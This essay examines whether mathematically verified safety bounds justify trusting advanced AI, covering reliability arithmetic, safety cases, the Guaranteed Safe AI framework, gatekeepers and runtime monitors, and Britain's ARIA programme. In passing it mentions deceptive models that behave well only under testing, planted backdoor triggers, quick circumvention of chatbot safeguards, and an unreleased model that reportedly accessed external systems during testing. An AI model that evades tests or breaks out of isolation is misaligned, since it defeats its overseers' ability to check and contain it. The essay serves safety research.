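# Can verified limits on behaviour justify trusting advanced AI in operation?

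## What a proof of safe behaviour says, and what trust requires

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. An engineer writes the requirement and a description of the system in a precise language, then uses a computer program to generate or check a proof that the system, as described, meets the requirement. The proof covers every case the description allows, including those nobody thought to test. Much of the literature concerns software whose failure can kill people, such as the programs that control aircraft or shut down nuclear reactors.

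Some researchers now want to apply the method to advanced AI. They argue that a mathematically proved limit on what an AI system can do is the strongest safety guarantee possible, and that trust in powerful systems should rest on such limits. Critics reply that a proof shows only that a system follows a stated rule within a stated model, which doesn't fully describe the world the system operates in. To follow the dispute, readers need a few terms from verification, some arithmetic about rare failures, and an account of what it means to trust a machine.

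### A thermostat with a proof

Take a thermostat that must never heat a room above 25 °C. Once a minute it reads a temperature sensor. If the reading is 23 °C or lower, it runs the heater for the next minute; otherwise it keeps the heater off. Any proof about this device needs assumptions about its surroundings. Suppose the heater warms the room by at most 0.5 °C a minute, the room does not warm up while the heater is off, the sensor is never wrong by more than 1 °C, the heater responds to the switch at once, and the room starts at or below 25 °C.

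The proof starts from any reading at which the room is at or below 25 °C. If the sensor shows 23 °C or lower, the true temperature is at most 24 °C, and a minute of heating raises it to at most 24.5 °C. If the sensor shows more than 23 °C, the heater stays off and the room gets no warmer. Either way, the room is still within the limit at the next reading, so the same argument applies to every later reading for as long as the device runs.

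The requirement that the room never exceed 25 °C is the *specification*, the precise statement of acceptable behaviour. The list of facts about the heater, room and sensor is the *world model*. A *verifier* is the program or procedure that checks whether the thermostat meets the specification, and it is *sound* if it never declares a property proved when the property is false in the model. The *certificate* is a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check, here the full two-case argument. The result, a maximum of 25 °C given the listed facts, is a *verified bound*. The *trusted base* is everything the guarantee depends on that nobody has proved correct: the world model, the checking program, the compiler that turned the rule into machine code, the processor, and the judgement that 25 °C was the right limit.

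A thermostat proven to keep a room below a maximum temperature can still fail if the proof's world model leaves out sunlight. Afternoon sun could heat the room past the limit, to 28 °C, with the heater off, even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification can also be at fault. If it sets only a maximum temperature, a thermostat that never turns the heater on satisfies it even when the pipes freeze.

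In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) ranked these weak points by how much they worried him, drawing partly on his own experience verifying systems. He thought wrong requirements were the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, but he put them outside the scope of verification because an error there undermines the case for the whole system, not just its software. Within that scope, he worried most that people would translate requirements and assumptions wrongly into the formal language, so that the verification "may not mean what we think it means". He ranked gaps second, such as those between the design that engineers analysed and the code that runs, and flaws in the proof tool last. All the major tools had had flaws, he wrote, but he knew of no false result that had reached wider use.

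Engineers know how to reduce that last hazard better than the others. A theorem prover may be a huge program, but it can send every step through a small core of basic rules, so that only the core has to be right. Rushby's example is HOL Light, whose core is about 400 lines long. Alternatively, a prover can write out a log of its proof as a certificate, which a separate, simpler program checks, so nobody has to trust the prover itself.

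### Two claims about proof

Arguments for verified AI often run two claims together. The *comparative claim* is that proof gives the strongest guarantee attainable. The *sufficiency claim* is that such a guarantee is enough to justify trusting a system in operation. (A further claim, that nobody can make advanced AI safe without proof, belongs to the research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI.)

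Neither claim implies the other. The strongest evidence available may still be insufficient, just as the largest lifeboat on a ship may be too small. Conversely, a month of ordinary use may be all the evidence anyone needs about a kettle, even though a proof would be stronger. Rushby (2007) described a demand for sufficiency in *What Use is Verified Software?*, remarking that the world at large cares little for verified software and wants trustworthy and cost-effective systems that do their jobs well.

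It is hard to get from a proof of safe behaviour to justified trust in operation, because a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its environment, and that description may not match the real world. Computer scientists and philosophers had already argued over this problem when Littlewood and Strigini set it out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Proofs can also contain errors. Littlewood and Strigini expected better proof techniques to reduce that problem greatly, but such techniques do nothing about a mismatch between the description and the world. They thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they saw no such problems in 1993.

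### Why testing runs out

The comparative claim is persuasive mostly because the alternative is weak. In civil aircraft, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the entire life of an aircraft type. Rushby explains the usual numerical limit using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10⁷ hours. If ten subsystems each have ten ways of failing catastrophically, the limit for each of those hundred failures is about 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion.

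If failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). Claiming with 99% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹ requires a failure-free run long enough that a system with λ = 10⁻⁹ would have only a 1% chance of completing it. That run lasts t = ln 100 / 10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 billion hours (some 525,000 years).

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a first failure, but not enough to make such testing practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that the expected time to a first failure would be 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

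Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to extrapolate the improvement from fixing bugs as they appear. For one program, the trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

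Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

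According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a system runs for t hours without failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give it even odds of running another t hours without failure. Anyone who wants even odds on a billion hours must therefore watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or already have a strong belief in its reliability from some other source.

A proof looks like that other source, because the thermostat argument holds for any number of minutes, which no amount of testing could establish. But Butler and Finelli note that experiments can compare verification with other methods only at low or moderate reliability. At one failure in a billion hours, where people most want verification to be better, nobody can confirm by measurement that it is, and the choice rests on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiment. Tests in the real environment can also check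 a proof's assumptions, which the proof itself cannot do, and Rushby recommends thorough testing of verified software partly for that reason.

### The assumptions enter the sum

The effect of doubtful assumptions is easy to calculate. Let H be the event that the system causes harm during some fixed period. Let A be the event that everything the proof takes for granted is true, including that the specification really does capture the harm. Then, by the ordinary rules of probability,

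P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A).

The proof gives P(H | A) ≤ b. P(A) is at most 1. So is P(H | not A), about which the proof gives no information whatever. Hence

**P(H) ≤ b + P(A fails).**

If b is 10⁻⁹ and the assumptions have a 1% chance of failing, the bound is 0.010000001, and b contributes only one part in ten million of it. Improving b to 10⁻¹² would make almost no difference, whereas halving the chance of a failed assumption would almost halve the bound. For a proof like the thermostat's, which rules out the harm entirely within the model, b is zero and the bound equals P(A fails).

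One per cent is a plausible figure for P(A fails). A usually combines many assumptions, and the chance that at least one is false can be as high as the sum of their separate chances. Ten assumptions, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false, can therefore reach one per cent. An hourly failure rate must be converted into a probability for the whole period of operation before it is added to P(A fails). The chance that the specification is wrong needs no such conversion, because a wrong specification is wrong from the first hour.

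The starting point is an equation that *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses to challenge scientific estimates of tiny risks, with the Large Hadron Collider as its test case. If a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. In an extreme case described in the legal study *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that small.

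Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. They argue that doubt should raise an extremely low estimate, however, because almost any other value is higher. They also argue that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, because both arguments would have to be wrong. This is their reply to the objection that the doubt never goes away and so makes the exercise hopeless.

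Their example also shows that b + P(A fails) is an upper bound, and the true risk may be far lower. If a failed assumption leads to harm only one time in a thousand, the 1% above adds just one in 100,000 to the risk. But justifying this lower figure requires evidence about what the system does outside the model, which the proof doesn't provide. The figure is particularly hard to defend when something is looking for a way round the limit. Rushby notes that people who test secure systems by attacking them explicitly target the assumptions of the proof, as the most attractive points of attack.

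According to Ord and colleagues, a sound argument needs an adequate background theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. A machine-checked proof reduces P(A fails) mostly by removing calculation errors, and it leaves the theory and the model as uncertain as they were. Calculation errors are still common enough to be worth removing. For example, a standard search routine in Java had a bug for nine years that appeared only with very large lists.

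### The probability of perfection

Reliability engineers had arrived at a similar formula. Bev Littlewood suggested that for very simple software one could estimate the probability that it will *never* fail, instead of how often it fails. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls such software "perfect". Perfect software never fails, so even if imperfect software is certain to fail, the chance of a failure is no greater than the chance that the software is imperfect. This is the bound above with b = 0 and "the software is perfect" as A.

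Perfection is a stronger property than correctness. Software is correct if it meets its written requirements, and perfect if it never suffers a critical failure however long it runs, which means the requirements must also have been right. A valid proof of correctness is therefore only evidence for perfection. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, so software that is perfect in one environment may not be perfect in another.

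The idea is most useful for systems with two channels. At the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, a complex protection system with about 100,000 lines of code sits beside a much simpler hard-wired one, and either can shut the reactor down. Two complex programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, so one cannot multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail. But Littlewood and Rushby showed that one can multiply the failure probability of a complex channel by the probability that a simple channel is imperfect, once both numbers are known. This works because knowing that the simple channel has a flaw somewhere does not help predict whether the complex one will fail on a given occasion. If each probability is 10⁻⁴, the product is 10⁻⁸.

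But assessors do not know the numbers for certain, and both channels may share a mistake, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for these common causes and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a conservative value. The bound becomes roughly 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁸, and C accounts for 99.9% of it. For the same reason, British assessors commonly refuse to accept any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a whole system.

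Aircraft designers use a similar arrangement, in which a simple monitor watches a complex subsystem. A related method, *runtime enforcement*, checks each action as the system runs and blocks those that break a rule. Several of the AI proposals discussed later take this form. Overly cautious checks can also make A fail, because operators may switch them off. Jackson (2009), in *Hazards of Verification*, gives the example of the Boeing 747 that flew into the ground in Guam in 1997. A safe-altitude warning system might have prevented the accident, but people had disabled it because it gave too many false alarms.

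### Reliance, trust and warranted trust

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance. A broken alarm clock may disappoint the people who rely on it, but it has not betrayed them. On the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust, though some philosophers disagree. Whether an AI system could betray anyone is debatable, but the value of a verified bound does not depend on the answer, because the user is exposed to what the system does in either case.

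*Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also says that trust involves risk and that a guarantee removes the need for it. This is more troublesome for the sufficiency claim because, taken strictly, it implies that a perfect guarantee would make trust in the system unnecessary instead of justifying it. Real proofs are not perfect guarantees, since their assumptions can fail, but they do change what has to be trusted. The owner of the proved thermostat need not take the switching rule on faith, but still depends on whoever measured the heater and calibrated the sensor.

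Many accounts treat trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another *to do something* or trusts them with something. Annette Baier's version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, is "A trusts B with valued item C". In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to AI. They hold that a user trusts an AI model when the user is vulnerable to its decisions and believes that it will keep to some contract, meaning a particular expected behaviour. They argue that all trust in AI is of this kind and that any discussion of it must make the contract explicit. The contract also depends on context. For example, a medical classifier may do well on samples like its training data and badly on samples with unusual features.

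This account suits verified bounds well, because the specification states the contract and the world model describes the context. Engineers reached much the same position without the philosophy. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the premise that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. "The system is proved safe" is not explicit enough, because it leaves out which properties were proved and under what conditions they hold.

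A person can believe in a contract without good reason. For Jacovi and colleagues, trust is *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The survey *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust in a contract may have no connection with how trustworthy the system is, and that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Someone who relies on the thermostat because its box is labelled "proved", without knowing what the proof covers, may turn out to be right, but only by luck. In what follows, *warranted trust* means reliance based on evidence about how the system will behave. A proof contributes to it when the user's reliance matches the proved property and there is evidence that the assumptions hold where the system operates.

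### The safety case

A *safety case* is the document that joins a proof to that further evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and examines how the practice carries over from safety-critical industries to frontier AI. Rushby describes three parts of a case: claims about the losses to avoid and how much risk is tolerable, evidence about the system and how its makers built it, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. A supported claim about one component can serve as evidence in the case for the whole system. Part of a case for the thermostat might look like this.

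| Claim | Evidence | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| The room never exceeds 25 °C in the model | Certificate that a separate program has checked | b |
| The heater adds at most 0.5 °C a minute | Timed measurements in this room | P(A fails) |
| The room does not warm with the heater off | Temperature records from sunny days | P(A fails) |
| The sensor is within 1 °C of the truth | Calibration record | P(A fails) |
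| 25 °C is the right limit | Advice from those who know what the room is for | P(A fails) |

Only the first row contains a proof. The third row would have exposed the missing sun if someone had thought to collect the records in summer. Even a thorough case leaves some doubt. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider this inevitable because one can rarely be certain that a claim about safety or reliability is true. They therefore expect expert judgement to remain important.

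The words "in a given context" matter because an AI system, unlike a thermostat fixed to a wall, may be in *open-ended operation*, where its tasks, tools, surroundings or the system itself can change in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Each change can undo the evidence for an assumption while leaving the certificate intact. Isolation from outside systems is one such assumption, and it can fail even before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

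## Guaranteed Safe AI and the British programme built on it

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of research projects that aim to provide a mathematical guarantee, before an AI system is deployed, that the harm it can do is limited. Its supporters make some of the strongest claims that this approach is better than the alternatives, and some argue that it is the only route to safe advanced AI.

Two papers developed the case. In the bolder one, *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described proof as the only path to controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) then gave the approach its name and a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Tegmark and Omohundro were among its 17 authors, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell,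 two of the best-known researchers in the field.

### The argument

At its strongest, the argument has seven premises, some of which support the comparative claim and some the sufficiency claim.

1. AI systems will become able to cause catastrophic harm, and some people or AI systems will look for ways to make that happen. (Both claims)
2. Tests sample a system's behaviour, so they can reveal a dangerous flaw but cannot show that none remains. (Comparative)
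3. A proof covers every case in its model. If no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events violates the property, and a capable attacker may find it. (Comparative)
4. No AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and a short, simple program can check a proof. People can therefore use proofs supplied by an AI system they don't trust. (Comparative)
5. People can build a world model that covers every effect of the system that matters to the specification. (Sufficiency)
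6. People can write a specification that rules out the harms they care about. (Sufficiency)
7. The system can affect the world only through actions that a verifier has approved, and a safe backup takes over when the verifier approves none. (Sufficiency)

The premises about testing and proof are hard to dispute, apart from the step in which Tegmark and Omohundro derive the claim about missing proofs from Gödel's completeness theorem. By that theorem, any statement true in all models has a proof. For a computer, the reasoning is simple because the machine has a finite number of states. In principle, someone could list every state it can reach and look for a violation. If there is none, the list itself is a proof of safety.

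In practice nobody could write the list, since a single kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. A property can therefore hold without anyone having a proof of it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a world could be safe without such a proof, but reply that people would then have to act on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. That is a good reason to want explicit proofs. But the theorem concerns the states of a computer, and most of the harms at issue happen to people and things outside it, so any proof about those harms depends on the world model and the specification.

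The papers also differ on whether proof is necessary. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is likely the only way to avoid existential risk, and ask whether $1 trillion or $50 trillion would be too much to pay for it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that their approach "may be necessary" and recommend a portfolio that includes ordinary testing. They also describe another possible way to get a guarantee, by extracting a readable set of rules from a neural network and proving things about those rules directly.

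### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. Such software comes with a proof that running it will meet a stated specification. They would build the check into hardware, so that a drone or a graphics processor would run only programs with valid proofs. They expect these programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would turn those methods into code with proofs.

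Dalrymple and colleagues allow an AI system to remain a black box, which nobody has to understand or rewrite, as long as a verifier shows that its outputs meet the specification in the world model. They ask for a world model that covers all the potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allows for more than can really happen, as a precaution. The thermostat's model did this by assuming that the heater warms the room by *at most* 0.5 °C a minute.

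This kind of caution also helps with human behaviour, which nobody can predict exactly. A model can list a range of possible behaviours without assigning a probability to each, and the proof must then hold for all of them. A wider range is a safer assumption, but a very wide one may make it impossible to prove any action safe.

For each component, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would give if they worked.

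| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Test templates with random content |
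| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
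| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, searching first where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, but for different reasons. Level 5 omits one because some properties, such as a rule about what a program may output, can hold whatever happens outside the program. Designers can also mix levels, for example by modelling a sensor rigorously and its human users more loosely.

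A system can qualify as "guaranteed safe" under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of Guaranteed Safe AI without having a verified bound. Such a bound appears only at verifier levels 9 and 10. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, but their definition also admits asymptotic guarantees, under which an estimate approaches the right answer as computing time grows. Without a limit on the remaining error, such an estimate could be far off when someone relies on it.

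### One decision on a power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding plan of the British programme, calls the device that applies these checks a *gatekeeper*. Dalrymple wanted to adapt the most capable AI models for three jobs: helping experts write the world model and specification, searching for proofs, and training a controller whose behaviour is easy to verify. If verification failed, a more cautious backup controller would take over, giving up some performance for a guarantee that holds in more situations.

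One of his candidate uses was balancing electricity grids. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one such project, SAGEflex, which aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Its controllers would learn by trial and error. According to the university, grid operators have not adopted such methods because they lack safety guarantees.

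In a simplified example, an AI controller decides every five minutes how many electric cars in a district may charge. Two power lines supply the district, each able to carry 300 megawatts (MW), and an overload cuts power to everyone. Under the specification, the chance of the district losing power in the next five minutes must be no more than one in a million.

The world model contains these facts:

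- Demand apart from the cars will be between 220 and 260 MW, with no probabilities attached.
- Each charging car adds 7 kilowatts.
- Each line fails about once a year, so its chance of failing in any five minutes is about 1 in 100,000.
- A storm can bring down both lines, so the chance of losing both in the same five minutes may be as high as 1 in 10 million.

At six in the evening, the controller proposes to let 20,000 cars charge, adding 140 MW. Total demand could then reach 400 MW, which would need both lines, so the failure of either would black out the district. The chance of that is about 2 in 100,000, or twenty times the limit, so the gatekeeper blocks the proposal.

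The controller next proposes charging 5,000 cars, which would add 35 MW. Total demand would then be at most 295 MW, which a single line can carry, so the district would lose power only if both lines failed. The chance of that is at most 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the limit. The verifier checks this argument and the gatekeeper lets the cars charge.

A few minutes later a meter shows demand apart from the cars at 275 MW. The proof assumed at most 260 MW, so it no longer applies. With the cars, the total is 310 MW, too much for one line. The gatekeeper disconnects the AI controller and hands over to the backup, which stops all charging. The backup relies on a weaker assumption, that demand apart from the cars stays below 300 MW.

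This works only if the backup can still keep the district safe when it takes over, so before each action the gatekeeper must check that the backup could do so afterwards. If the backup can keep the district safe at the start, and every approved action preserves that ability, then it can always do so as long as the model is accurate. The proof about the thermostat had the same structure.

The calculated chance of losing both lines depends heavily on how the model represents storms. A model in which the lines fail independently would have given a chance of 1 in 10 billion, a thousand times lower than the figure above. That number would have been wrong, even though the proof would have been just as valid.

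Dalrymple proposed a subtler specification, which would limit the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Under this specification, a storm that brings down both lines doesn't count against the controller, because the blackout would have happened anyway. The hard part is defining harm in cases less clear-cut than a blackout.

### Certificates for larger systems

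A grid with millions of devices has too many cases for anyone to work through by hand. Dalrymple listed several kinds of certificate that AI might find instead. One kind, the *barrier certificate*, can work as a danger score. Suppose a function V gives every state of the grid a number that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the district has no power. If the expected value of V never rises from one step to the next, the chance of ever losing power, starting from state x, is at most V(x). If the chance were higher, the expected value of V would have to rise above V(x).

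On a real grid some danger is always present, so the expected score may rise slightly at each step. If it rises by at most c per step, then over n steps

P(power loss) ≤ V(x) + nc.

The bound gets weaker as the period gets longer. Finding a suitable V may require a neural network and a lot of computing. Checking V usually takes much less computing, because the verifier only has to confirm that V meets the conditions. Even that can be slow for a large system, and the general limits on what any program can decide about other programs also apply. When the gatekeeper runs out of time, it has to refuse the action, even if the action was safe.

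### The case against the alternatives

Dalrymple argued that testing was inadequate. An evaluation puts a finite set of questions to a model, while users can ask anything. Users can also connect a model to other programs that call it repeatedly, which multiplies the situations testers would have to cover. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but they can't try everything, and their work is hard to scale up.

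According to Dalrymple and colleagues, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of release. They add that someone could plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect in a model, and that a deceptive system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Even accurate test results can go out of date. A driverless car may complete a million safe miles, but human drivers may then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

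They also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade. This is good evidence that theory can achieve what trial and error can't. It is weaker evidence for formal proof, because engineers made the improvement with calculation, safety margins, inspection and better materials, not machine-checked proofs about individual bridges.

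Alignment training adjusts a model to behave as people prefer, often by rewarding answers that human judges like. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this valuable but inadequate against adversaries. They cite a theoretical result that if training makes bad behaviour rarer but doesn't eliminate it, the model remains open to hostile prompts. Anyone can also undo the training once a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, and the weights of one Meta model leaked within a week of its release to academics. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a system may fail to adopt the intended goal even when its developers specify it correctly.

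Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on it to turn networks into code that people can verify, but they don't regard understanding a network as a guarantee in itself. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that modelling the world may often be easier than interpreting the AI that acts in it. For example, the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. They treat the general claim as an empirical question, and chess may favour their view because its rules are a complete model of the game.

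These criticisms strengthen the comparative claim but do not support the premises about the world model and the specification, since the failure of testing does not make a model of human society more accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

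The point about stating assumptions is right, and it explains why outsiders can audit a proof-based case more easily than a claim that testers found nothing. The argument from dangerous AI is less convincing. A model that covers only the events one harmful plan depends on is enough to carry out that plan, but a guarantee needs a model that covers every route to harm, including routes nobody has thought of.

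### Monitoring, short horizons and existing uses

Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework and later became director of the British programme, has defended the approach against the objection that no model will stay accurate for long. She points to monitors, shorter time horizons and systems where proof already works.

The meter in the grid example is a *runtime monitor*, which compares what happens with what the model allows. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, includes such monitoring as an added layer of defence. One might object that a true guarantee would need no monitor, but monitoring limits the damage when an assumption fails. If a working monitor and backup always prevent harm, the earlier bound improves to

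P(H) ≤ b + P(A fails) × P(monitor or backup fails | A fails).

If there is a 1% chance that an assumption fails, and the monitor and backup deal with 99% of such failures in time, the second term falls from 1% to 0.01%. Engineers can estimate the new factor by deliberately breaking assumptions in trials, but they can only test the assumptions they have thought of. A monitor does not help when the specification is wrong. If the grid's specification leaves out a neighbouring district, every reading can be consistent with the model while that district loses power.

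To limit how long a proof has to hold, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They also calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is 1 in 10 million for the grid. An hour contains 12 five-minute decisions, so the probability of safety over an hour is above 99.9998%. Over a year, which contains 105,120 decisions, it is about 98.95%. Dividing the year into hours doesn't remove that 1% risk, because the hourly risks add up, but it makes each proof easier to find and lets operators correct the model between approvals. Slow harms remain a problem. If the controller's choices gradually wear out a transformer, every hourly proof may be valid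 until the transformer fails.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have already written world models by hand for aircraft and driverless-car controllers. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research project in which formally verified software, including software on a helicopter, withstood sustained attack. These cases show that the method works for components with a fixed job in a setting that engineers understand. Ammann acknowledges that proofs have historically been hard to scale to larger systems. Her programme's main technical bet is that AI can remove that obstacle.

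### Can it compete with general-purpose AI?

A safety guarantee does not help if people choose AI systems that lack one. Dalrymple set out to refute two forms of this objection: that training a provably safe system would not be economically competitive, and that businesses would choose mainstream AI even if the safe system were competitive.

The objection is strong. Companies buy general-purpose AI because it can attempt almost any task they can describe. Dalrymple looked for early uses in areas that scientists already understand, that are not too chaotic to predict, and that have existing methods to compare against. Dalrymple and colleagues explain how hard it would be even to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. The approach therefore looks most feasible in closed technical domains, but it is considered urgent mainly because of general systems that operate outside them.

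Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance from replacing a neural network with ordinary code. They think neural networks are special because of how well they learn, and that code could carry out a learned method just as efficiently. But someone must first extract the method from the network. They concede that an AI system able to translate all its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, and some researchers think waiting until then would be too late. They propose having a different AI system extract the knowledge instead.

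Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the costs would fall over time, because developers could reuse a good specification and a good verification method, whereas they have to repeat expensive tests for each new model. This is plausible for a power grid, where the physics stays the same from one controller to the next. It is less plausible for a general assistant that gains new tools every few months, because each tool adds effects that the world model has to cover.

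Dalrymple's most interesting reply was that safeguarded AI need not match unrestricted AI. He used a simplified game-theoretic model in which governments and companies decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He argued that cooperation could become rational if the safe route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. He thought the prevailing view was that it would take 30 years and deliver 3%, but that after a successful programme the reality might be nearer 10 years and 20%. These figures are assumptions. The argument also presupposes an agreement, because a company not bound by one has no reason to accept 20% of the value it could get from unrestricted AI.

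Proofs could make such an agreement easier to reach. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that rivals can check a certificate without trusting whoever produced it, and they compare this to the inspections that made some nuclear treaties possible.

### The £59 million programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, gave Dalrymple £59 million to pursue the idea. ARIA (2025) said the aim was to build "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents. Dalrymple published his plan in February 2024, and work began in mid-2024. When Bengio joined as scientific director, t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* reported that such gatekeepers were still purely hypothetical and that existing verification methods worked only on fairly small systems.

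Dalrymple divided the programme into three areas. The first would create the languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs. The second would use machine learning to train a controller with verified safety limits that also outperformed uncertified ones, at least in simulation. The third would put a safeguarded system into real use. By the end, he hoped to demonstrate an AI tool that improved on existing operations in both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field.

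His standard for proof was looser than the programme's language suggested. After consulting other experts, he widened the machine-learning area to accept verifier levels 7 to 9. Level 7 is below the minimum that he and his co-authors had set for strong guarantees. The programme could therefore have met its own requirements without producing a verified bound.

The applications area started with small projects. By April 2025 it had nine teams, and the University of Oxford led two of them, one working on SAGEflex and the other on AI that runs business processes. ARIA planned the machine-learning area as a single large effort. Its *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals dated 25 June, invited bids for a new machine-learning organisation. ARIA planned to give the organisation £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, and had offered up to five teams three and a half months of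 funding to prepare their bids.

ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a winner. In ARIA's November interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would soon appear in commercial models anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the bids would succeed. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once when Dalrymple mentioned this.

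Dalrymple attributes the cancellation to timing and value for money. ARIA did not train a controller, put a gatekeeper in front of it and find that the design failed. It also never ran the part of the programme designed to show that a verified controller could compete, so the cancellation is not evidence for or against the argument for proof. On feasibility, it provides only the director's forecast that general models would become good at writing proofs without special training. If he is right, proofs will become easier to produce, but the dangerous systems they are supposed to limit will also arrive sooner.

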